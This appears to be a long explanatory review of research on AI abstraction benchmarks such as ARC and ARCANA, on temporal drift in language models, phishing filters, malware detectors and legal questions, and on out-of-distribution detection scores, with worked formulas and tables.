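| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
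| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

o3 did slightly better on text than people did on images, and almost completely failed on images unless it could run image-processing code.

The researchers also asked each model to state its rule, and grouped the rules by whether they used the intended concept. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colour codes that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. The rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

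When o3 worked on text with Python available, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended concept or was wrong. The figure for people was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules too unclear to classify. People might also have used number tricks if they had seen digits instead of colours, but nobody has tested this. The models' stated rules seem informative, since the models' grids matched them in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

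Low scores on images, by contrast, underestimate how often o3 found the pattern. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the images but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Models often got the size of the grid wrong, so part of the failure was in seeing and drawing the grids.

If models rely on the digits, replacing the digits should lower their accuracy. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as ! and & and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual notation.

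That is plausible, but grids of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, whatever its training data. Shuffling the ten digits would be a cleaner test because it keeps the familiar format and changes only which digit stands for which colour. GPT-5.2 still solved roughly four fifths as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the new notation as it did with digits, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

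### Using a rule in more than one way

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more than apply it once. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on five other uses of each ARC rule: writing a program for it, judging whether five pairs of grids follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and finding a possible input for a given output.

On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the models produced the right output grid for 63% to 89%, but succeeded at all five other uses for only 21% to 58%. Part of this gap arises because succeeding at all five uses is harder than succeeding at one. A model that succeeded at each use 90% of the time, independently, would succeed at all five only 59% of the time. But the gap varied a great deal between models. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on output grids, 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, but the two scored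 about the same on the five uses together.

The team made 50 new puzzles by hand, and no model managed all five uses on more than 8% of them. These puzzles are probably harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, since accuracy on the output grids was also lower. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it. This is a loose check, and it provides no human score for comparison. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort.

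*PotARCin* reports that when a model wrote a correct program but got another use wrong, the two answers agreed in only 21% of cases on ARC-AGI-1, and presents this as direct evidence that models contradict themselves. But low agreement is almost guaranteed here, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. It is more informative to compare testing different uses with repeating the same one. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully solved, testing five uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and testing one use five times did so in 20.2%. Much of the inconsistency therefore appears even when the model only repeats the same kind of task.

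### New puzzles for old concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts and used it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. Of the eight open reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, solving 63.5% of the test grids.

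The model got all ten grids right in 23.2% of the puzzles. If it had a 63.5% chance on each grid regardless of the puzzle, it would have got all ten right in about 1% of them. Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it grasped some rules fully and others partly or not at all. In 68.9% of the puzzles, at least one of the models solved all ten grids, which suggests that unsolvable puzzles are not the main reason for the model's low score.

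The reasoning models averaged 31.2% on the new puzzles and 54.4% on the original ConceptARC. Familiarity with the old puzzles could explain the gap, but the new ones also differ in form. In the original, puzzles about counting usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as stripes over the input grid. The models ranked similarly on both sets.

Mondorf and colleagues then examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. They took a puzzle, a second that shared some property with it, and a third that didn't, and measured how often the model's representation of the first was closer to the second than to the third, where chance is 50%. For Qwen3.5-27B, this rate peaked at 73.4% when the shared property was the operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. At the same layer of the network, it was 64.5% for the concept and 62.5% for the layout of the grid.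 When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the rate for operations fell by less than two percentage points.

So the model grouped puzzles by what has to be done to the objects more than by ideas such as inside and outside. This is a form of abstraction, since the same operation can occur in grids that look very different, but it isn't quite the one the benchmark's designers had in mind. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody has yet altered these representations to see whether the answers change, as Wessel did by copying activity between prompts.

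In the same study, the researchers trained a network with only about 18 million parameters on the three worked examples of every puzzle, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models. The comparison isn't fair to the language models, which had three examples and no training on these puzzles. But a high score on this kind of test can come from having many examples of each rule.

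### Distant analogies

ConceptARC's rules concern shapes and positions, while those in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) come from things in the world, such as melting ice, burning candles or gears. In one puzzle, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. When ice touches hot water, the ice melts and both become cold water, without changing the number of cells. The solver sees only coloured cells and isn't told that they represent water. This resembles the case of the parcel and the driving licence.

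Eighty undergraduates and four models attempted the 200 puzzles. People had one attempt at each puzzle, while the models had twelve. The score below counts a puzzle as solved if any of a model's twelve attempts succeeded.

| Solver | Attempts | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 58.4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 12 | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 7.2% |

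The extra attempts favour the models, so the real gap is wider than the table shows. Counting answers with one or two wrong cells as correct also widens the gap, raising people's score to 69.0% and GPT 5.2's to 51.2%.

Other features of the study may make the models look worse than they are. All four models date from late 2025. The researchers left each model's reasoning effort at its default, which can differ between companies and may explain some of the difference in the models' results. One author graded every answer, so the study doesn't show how closely another grader would have agreed, although the strict scores leave little room for judgement. The participants were students, chosen because they would probably know the physics involved.

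A correct answer does not show that the solver used the analogy. A puzzle based on Kepler's second law, which says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, can be solved by noticing that the number of purple cells never changes. Only one of six people solved it. Across all the puzzles, people who named a fitting analogy were more likely to get the grid right, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro identified the analogy in the pulley puzzles every time and got 67% right, whereas GPT 5.2 never identified it and got none right.

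### The rise in ARC-AGI scores

Progress on the main ARC benchmarks has been very fast. In the 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved about 54% of the private test puzzles. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of o3 scored 88% on a different set at its high-effort setting (Beger and colleagues). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The model has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

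The ARC-AGI-3 score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 depended on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

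TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a large gain. In the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. Much of what held it back in the standard harness was evidently the loss of its earlier work, which a person playing the game doesn't suffer. The 99.9% is therefore informative about whether Astra can find the rules of a new game, though the 62.7% is better for comparing models.

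### Abstraction or familiarity with such puzzles

This rise may have happened because models have become better at finding abstract rules, or because they have seen many more puzzles of this kind, so fewer of the test puzzles are new to them. *PotARCin* notes that companies have reported training o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles.

The results above suggest that familiarity explains only part of the models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced digits, and the open models did worse on the new puzzles in ConceptARC-100 than on the public set. Claude's rule about the second smallest colour code is a shortcut that training on one notation might encourage. But the models still solved some of the altered problems, and a model that had learned only the notation would have failed almost completely without the digits.

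Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence for abstraction. ARC Prize tests models on unpublished games, so Astra could not have memorised them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize observed that it wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. Trial and error or recall of similar screens would not produce such rules. But Astra may still have practised on other games with similar mechanics, and people outside OpenAI can't check how much it did.

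Both readings may be correct. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment, training on many different tasks led a transformer to learn a general method instead of a list of known tasks. Training on thousands of varied puzzles could likewise teach a language model real abstraction within the range of those puzzles. How far that abstraction extends beyond that range is an open question. ARCANA tests this with rules drawn from pulleys and melting ice, and the models of late 2025 still did clearly worse on it than people.

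The studies in which altered or unfamiliar puzzles reduced accuracy most all tested models older than Astra, often at low or medium reasoning effort, so their results may not apply to it. The obvious next experiment is to test Astra on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it may have practised on, once with the usual digits and once with the digits shuffled, and then on the ARCANA puzzles with a single attempt each. If its accuracy fell on ARCANA but not when the digits were shuffled, it would have learned rules that don't depend on the notation but are still limited to familiar kinds of puzzle.

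## How recognition declines as training data ages

Researchers created the altered puzzles deliberately, but most systems encounter new variants because time has passed since their developers collected the training data. Researchers call this gradual distribution shift temporal drift. It can make a phishing filter worse from month to month even though the filter itself stays the same.

Several things go out of date at different speeds. The mix of inputs changes when job scams replace parcel scams. Vocabulary and style change when people start writing about QR codes, or when fraudsters stop making spelling mistakes. Facts change when the courier moves to a new web address. The meaning of a label changes when a request for a fee that used to be fraudulent becomes genuine. The developer's test set ages too, because it keeps measuring accuracy on mail from the year she put it together.

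A simple calculation shows how fast a changing mix of inputs can matter. Suppose again that the filter is right on 98% of messages from variants it knows and on 60% of the others. Each month, new variants replace 5% of the known ones that are still in circulation. After t months, a share of 0.95^t of the traffic is still familiar, so

accuracy after t months = 0.98 × 0.95^t + 0.60 × (1 − 0.95^t)

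After a year, 54% of the traffic is familiar (0.95^12), and accuracy has dropped to about 81%. After two years it is 71%. Accuracy falls by 1.9 points in the first month but only 1.1 in the twelfth, because fewer familiar variants are left to disappear. Real drift is less regular, since old scams return and a single new scheme can make up most of the traffic within a week.

### Keeping the test fixed

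If a filter scores 98% on last year's mail and 81% on this year's, its training data may have aged, or this year's mail may be harder to classify. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues designed their experiments in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) to separate the two. They trained models on equal amounts of data from different periods and tested them on the same data from one period. They then measured how much worse the models did than one trained on data from the same period as the test set.

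Earlier that year, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues had used the term temporal generalisation in *Mind the Gap* (2021) for a model's ability to do well on data from after its training period. They objected that standard tests of language models didn't measure this ability, because the test texts came from the same years as the training texts. This overlap also makes it more likely that parts of the test end up in the training data. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) summarises the two groups' findings that language models got worse on text from beyond their training period and that making them larger did not fix this by itself. Luu and colleagues measured performance losses across eight tasks, and further training on newer text recovered only part of them.

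Thomas and colleagues used a similar comparison in October 2026 to study how web text ages. They took three large collections of web pages that developers use to train language models: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three begin in 2013, and they end between 2022 and 2025. For every year of every collection, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tested each model on text from the other years and computed its excess loss:

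ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

L(s,t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has an average loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and a model trained on 2020 text has 3.00. The difference, 0.10, is the excess loss, and it means the newer model gave the correct tokens about 10% more probability on average (e^0.10 = 1.105). If the older model had a loss of 2.90 on 2015 text, comparing its own two losses would give a difference of 0.20, twice the excess loss, because 2020 text was harder for both models.

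In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were close and grew smoothly as the gap widened. The loss was also larger when models predicted text written after their training data, as developers always need them to, than when they predicted earlier text. One likely reason is that recent pages still use old words and discuss old events, whereas a page from 2014 can't mention anything that happened in 2020.

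The researchers also examined how the text itself had changed. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. Some of this has little to do with how people write. The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites. In the two collections that extend far enough, the estimated share of machine-written text rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the other trends had started long before. Each year's excess loss therefore reflects changes in what the archive collected as well as changes in the language. The models were small, and the performance of a larger model trained on many years of text at once might decline more slowly.

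### A model that stops in 1918

The century-long gap in Kocur's own experiment makes it easier to see what an old model lacks. He trained three models from scratch on Polish texts published between 1800 and 1918, mostly issues of periodicals. He compared them with modern Polish models on 14 terms from the period and 14 from after it, each placed in a sentence in period style. Scores are in bits per byte, and a lower score means the model predicted the text better.

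| Model | Period terms | Terms from after 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Kocur's largest model (349 million parameters) | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik (modern, 1.6 billion parameters) | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2 (modern, 124 million parameters) | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The old model is better than either modern one on the vocabulary of its own time, so it isn't just a weak model. Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter modern documents out of the training data, which could have exaggerated the result. But the score was about the same, 4.00, on 14 other modern words, such as those for penicillin, radar and supermarket.

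Some new things are named with old words. The model's loss on the Polish for "Second World War" was only 0.73 bits per byte, because all three words were ordinary in 1900. Its loss on NKWD, the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, was 8.17. A developer who watches for unfamiliar vocabulary would notice NKWD but miss "Second World War".

The model's answers about later events show what can happen when the vocabulary of a prompt doesn't signal that its subject is new. Kocur gave the model eight sentences to complete, each of which would naturally end with a fact from after 1918. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It placed Poland's entry into the European Union in 1669, as a union of dynasties, and moved the heaviest fighting of the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 to an earlier uprising in 1830–31. Each time, the model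 wrote fluently about the most similar thing it had learned. A phishing filter makes much the same mistake when it groups the courier's genuine bill with last year's scams.

### Why recent scores predict best

A model's test scores can become outdated even when the model itself has not. Thomas and colleagues collected 12 datasets in which every example has a date, including patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and descriptions of software flaws. They scored models on each year separately.

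GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, two OpenAI models from 2026, took two of these tests without tools and with reasoning switched off. On SCIDOCA, where the model must identify the paper that a scientific passage cites, both did worse on more recent papers. On StreamingQA, which has questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both did better on more recent articles. Neither trend is clear evidence that the models' knowledge had aged. The news questions all concern events from years before the models existed. In SCIDOCA, the answer options are the papers that the source paper cites, so if reference lists have grown longer, newer questions have more wrong options. But because scores varied with year, a single average over all years does not measure how well a model handles current material.

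To see how quickly a score loses its value, the researchers used one year's score as the forecast for a later year. Across 19 open models and all 12 datasets, the forecasts got steadily worse as the gap grew from one year to eight. The frequency of large errors rose faster than that of small ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems sorted by release date, the average error was more than twice as large for twelve-month-old scores as for one-month-old scores.

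The reason is that scores mostly move gradually. Suppose a filter scores 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% in four successive years and 82% in the fifth. The average of the first four scores is 87%, which is 5 points too high, while the latest score is only 2 points too high. A straight line through the four scores would predict the fifth exactly, but real scores also jump about by chance, and a line can mistake a jump for a trend. Exponential smoothing is a compromise. It updates the forecast a little with each new score:

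new forecast = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous forecast

An α near 1 follows the latest score closely, while a small α averages over a longer past. The table shows the average error of several methods in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a neural network that forecasts time series of any kind.

| Forecast of the next score | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench (monthly) |
|---|---|---|---|
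| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The latest yearly score alone does nearly as well as any more elaborate method. Monthly scores are usually based on fewer examples, so smoothing them presumably helps by averaging out random variation.

On LiveCodeBench, the latest score still predicted performance with 39% less error than the average of past scores when the researchers used only months after each model's training cutoff, both for the forecast and for the past scores behind it. This restriction matters because models may have trained on the older problems and scored too well on them, which would make any average over the past misleading. Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. On Fakeddit, which tests whether a Reddit post's image and title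 are genuine, two models did much better on later posts, although all the posts dated from before the models' training cutoff. Their recent scores were again the best predictor of the next year's scores.

Old scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In one dataset, models assigned scientific papers to categories by their titles. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average over all past years for each of 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on was the best model in 10 of them. With monthly scores, the latest score predicted accuracy better than the long-run average did, but choosing by the latest score found the best model less often. Most of the improvement in prediction came from removing errors that all the models shared, which doesn't change which model comes first.

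### Temporal drift matrices

A temporal drift matrix combines the two kinds of comparison, between training periods and between test periods, in one table. Each row is a model trained on everything up to a certain period, and each column is a period on which the developer tests it. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, write the entry in row i and column j as

M_ij = perf(f_i, D_j)

where f_i is the model trained on data up to period i, D_j is the data from period j, and perf is a measure of performance such as accuracy. With invented figures, the matrix for a phishing filter might look like this:

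| Trained on mail up to | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| 2024 | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| 2025 | 94% | 95% | 96% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains each model's accuracy on new examples from the last period it trained on. Its average, here 95.3%, is the in-distribution score. The three cells above the diagonal contain accuracy on periods after the training data ends, and their average, 85%, is the future score. The decay is the difference, 10.3 points.

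The future score averages results over gaps of one and two years, but in a matrix that covers a century it averages over gaps from one year to many decades, so decay scores from datasets of different lengths aren't comparable. The later models also have more training data than the earlier ones, because each trains on everything up to its cutoff. Luu and colleagues avoided that by keeping the amount of training data constant, although cumulative training is closer to how developers usually retrain a system.

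### Sharp features and steady ones

Holzinger and Colletti used drift matrices to test whether some types of network age faster than others. Their longest series consists of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the networks labeled as male or female. Hairstyles, clothes and photo quality changed a great deal over that time.

Convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches of an image, did best on portraits from the same period as their training data, with up to about 92.8% accuracy. On portraits from later years, they lost almost 14 points, falling to about 79%. A small network of the simplest kind, with no built-in assumptions about images, started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points. Between these extremes were frozen pretrained encoders, which other developers had already trained on large image collections. The researchers left these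 encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer on the portraits. The encoders started below the convolutional networks and lost 7.9 to 10.4 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that separate the classes most sharply within a period are also the most specific to that period. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the answer fit this conclusion. When the training data extended to 1970 instead of 1950, the areas that influenced a convolutional network's answers narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to the eyes, while the simple network used the whole picture, including the background. The maps don't show that the features around the eyes caused the decline, and the researchers call their analysis descriptive.

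How much faster the more accurate networks declined also depends on how the decline is measured. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on this task, so the simple network began only 19 points above chance and lost 37% of that lead. The large convolutional network began 43 points above chance and lost 32%, so by this measure the simple network held up no better. The simple network was also much less accurate on future years, at 62% compared with 79%, so a developer would still prefer the convolutional network over that range. The convolutional network's advantage shrank with time, and on the most distant years all the networks were close to guessing.

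The second task was to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon product reviews from 2014 to 2023. The measure is an average squared error that gives rare ratings extra weight. Recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, had the lowest initial error, at 0.68 for the best, but their error grew by up to 0.128 on later reviews. A network that ignored word order started at about 0.76 and got worse by 0.075 to 0.089. The error of frozen encoders grew less than that of the trained networks, by 0.043 for DeBERTa-v3. But the encoders' errors started between 0.81 and 1.02, so even the best of them did worse on average on future reviews than the recurrent networks. According to Holzinger and Colletti, the order reverses for reviews far enough in the future, where the networks that had fitted the old reviews most closely were among the least accurate.

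On the third task, sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories, the pattern disappeared. Performance was measured as the chance that a paper from a category scores higher for that category than a paper from outside it. All the trained network types began between 97.2% and 98.1% and lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points. They all used the same frozen text encoder, RoBERTa, which had apparently already captured the topic, so no network could gain an early lead from features that would later fail. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on the reviews, was one of the two least steady here, losing 6.5 points. Steadiness therefore seems to depend on both the encoder and how it fits the task.

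Pretraining may have given the frozen encoders an unfair advantage. A final layer trained only on portraits up to 1950 still uses features from a network that learned from modern photographs. Likewise, RoBERTa dates from 2019, so it could have learned the vocabulary of papers that count as "future" for a model with a 2005 cutoff. A phishing filter in use can't rely on an encoder trained on next year's mail. The comparison between networks trained only on the portraits avoids this problem, but those networks also differed in size, and the smaller versions tended to decline less.

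### Malware and the random split

Malicious software changes partly because its authors want to avoid detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced much of machine learning's reported success at detecting it on Android phones to how researchers had split their data. For years, published scores had suggested that the problem was nearly solved despite these changes.

Most studies had used cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into several parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split almost always puts some members of each family in the training data, so the detector is tested on variants of families it was trained on. In use, it also has to recognise families that didn't exist when it was trained, which are closer to new kinds of malware than to variants.

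Pendlebury and colleagues tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
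| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The realistic test in the last row gives by far the lowest scores. Some of the drop may come from training on one year of apps instead of most of three, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of time. As with web text, detectors did better on apps older than their training data than on newer ones. In the third row, a detector can take a shortcut. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, it can appear to recognise malware by learning to recognise an app's age, for instance from whether the app uses a recent Android function.

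An unrealistic share of malware inflates the scores further. When 90% of the apps were malicious in both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the apps in chronological order. But a program that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.9. With 10% malware, it would score 0.18.

*DRMD* (2025), a paper on a newer detection method, lists the rules that have come out of this work. Training samples must be older than test samples, all test samples must come from the same time window, and the share of malware in the test must match the real one. It also gives the usual summary of a detector's scores over N successive periods, the area under time:

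AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_k [P(X_k) + P(X_{k+1})] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

where P(X_k) is the score in period k. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63. One with the same scores in reverse order gets the same value, so the measure can't tell a detector that is failing from one that is recovering.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Newer datasets cover much longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, described by features of their code and settings. In *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues cover the same years with 858,859 apps and also record how each app behaves in a test environment and how its functions call one another. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on three later periods. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, on a scale from 0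 to 100.

| Measure | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, code and settings only | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| F1, best combination of views | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |
| ROC-AUC, code and settings only | 98.4 | 82.3 | 84.0 |

Most of the loss had already happened by 2016–2017, and the combined detector then did better on the later period, so performance didn't simply fall with age. The later F1 scores also varied widely from year to year, with standard deviations of 24 to 32 points. The table slightly overstates the gain from combining views because it uses whichever combination worked best in each period, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

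The last row is more encouraging than the first. ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious app higher than a random harmless one, stayed above 80, so the detector kept some ability to tell the two apart. F1 can fall without any loss of that ability if the detector's fixed alarm threshold becomes unsuitable or the share of malware changes, and either may have happened here.

Malware authors were responsible for only part of the decline. When Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013, the harmless apps had changed more than the malicious ones, especially in how their functions call one another. The researchers think this reflects new Android functions and new habits among programmers. The detectors' list of code features came only from the 2013 training apps, so they could not take account of anything new, such as a permission that Android introduced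 in 2019. Detectors that each used one of the three views agreed well in 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than they would by chance.

Two studies suggest that continued training slows the decline but does not stop it. Kamol and colleagues gave one method 400 newly labelled apps each month, and its F1 on code and settings still fell from 95.9 in 2014 to 70.5 in 2018–2025. *MARD* (2026) reports that a detector with continual updates stayed at about 90% from 2017 to 2019, then dropped to 71% in 2021. *MARD* presents its own system, which tries to infer an attack's purpose, as stable over five years, but the system's developers made that comparison.

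### When the right answer changes

A detector from 2013 may fail on a new app, but its classification of an app from 2013 is still correct. In law, the correct answer to the same question can change. German tenants who objected to being given notice once had to do so in a signed letter. Parliament then amended one paragraph of the law, and since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that learned the old rule will now wrongly classify that email as invalid.

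Whether this is concept shift depends on what the input includes, as with the courier's fees. A good legal question includes a date, so the model has to have learned both versions of the rule and apply the one in force on that date.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 312 questions about German statutes. A language model wrote the questions from pairs of old and new provisions, and legal experts rejected more than half of the 697 drafts. For 115 of the questions, the law had changed after November 2024, which was later than both models' training cutoffs. Without access to any legal texts, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these questions and Claude on 24%, but neither gave fully correct reasoning on any of them.

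Prior and colleagues point out that many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that consistently applies the old rule should score below that, because the researchers chose questions on which the old and new rules disagree. Claude declined to answer 22 questions. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none, so a user would have had no sign that its answers were out of date.

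When the researchers supplied the version of the law that applied on the relevant date, both models reached the right outcome on 83% to 87% of the questions. The models could already apply the new rules and had lacked only the text. The aged malware detectors, by contrast, used features that could not represent what was new.

Newer training data would not solve the opposite problem, in which an old rule governs the case. In one test question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one is available. The order was unlawful because the law that lets the police decide this themselves took effect only that August. On 113 questions of this kind, three models that were recent at the time, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, reached the right outcome 35% to 50% of the time when given no legal texts.

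The evidence that models prefer recent law is weak. Models scored significantly worse on questions about older cases than on questions about newer ones only when they searched the web, which suggests that search results tend to show current versions of a statute. The low scores without legal texts may be partly due to the instructions, which told the models to rely solely on the texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. No texts were provided in that condition, so a model that declined was following its instructions. Another language model graded the answers, though its grades agreed closely with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192.

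Tests of legal knowledge can become outdated, just as models can. Prior and colleagues mention LEXAM, a collection of law-exam questions from 2016 to 2023, whose creators observed that some of its reference answers may no longer be correct. Where an answer is outdated, a model that had learned only the old law would score higher than one that had learned the current law.

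## Telling a new variant from a new kind of input

A filter with outdated training data would do less harm if it could identify messages it had not learned to judge and pass them to a person. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The filter should classify the QR-code parcel scam, a variant of a scam in its training data, and flag the calendar-app scheme, which is a new kind. But both differ from the training messages, and most detectors measure only how much a message differs from them.

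Whether an input is a new variant or a new kind also depends on what the classifier has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, but if the network has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat is a new variant of a class it has learned.

### Four scores for unfamiliarity

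A detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors use numbers that the classifier already computes. The network turns an input into a list of features, h, and then into one number for each class, the logit z_k. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), score = max_k p_k

A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose the filter gives one message logits of 6 for phishing and 1 for honest mail, and gives the calendar message logits of 2 and −3. Both get a phishing probability of 0.993, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The exemplar model's ratio has the same weakness. So a new kind of input that resembles one class slightly and the others even less can be classified with very high confidence.

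The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy score is 6.01 for the first message and 2.01 for the calendar message, so a threshold of 4 would flag only the calendar message. But logits also shrink when a familiar thing looks unusual. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a network had classified correctly. The network still classified it correctly, with 98% confidence, and the photograph's softmax score still ranked above those of 95.3% of a set of images from unknown classes. But its energy score ranked above those of only 83.7% of these images, down from 99% before the zoom.

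The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits:

D(x) = min_c √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and Σ describes how features vary within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose a message differs from the phishing average by 10 units on a feature with a standard deviation of 5, and by 3 units on a feature with a standard deviation of 1. Its distance is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. The score becomes unreliable when a class has several clusters. The average of parcel scams and tax scams may lie where there are no scams, and a new kind of message that falls there looks typical.

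Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an input's features h are from those of its k-th nearest training example. If the three nearest examples are at distances of 0.4, 2.1 and 2.3, the measured distance is 0.4 with k = 1 and 2.3 with k = 3. A larger k prevents one stray example from making a new kind of input look familiar, but it also makes a variant with only one stored example look like a new kind. The detector has to store the features of the training data and search them for every input, which takes memory and time.

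### How well the scores separate old from new

The usual measure is AUROC, which the malware studies call ROC-AUC. Here it is the chance that a detector gives a random input of a new kind a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one. If three familiar messages score 1, 2 and 6 and two of a new kind score 5 and 9, the new message scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't require a threshold or depend on how rare new kinds are.

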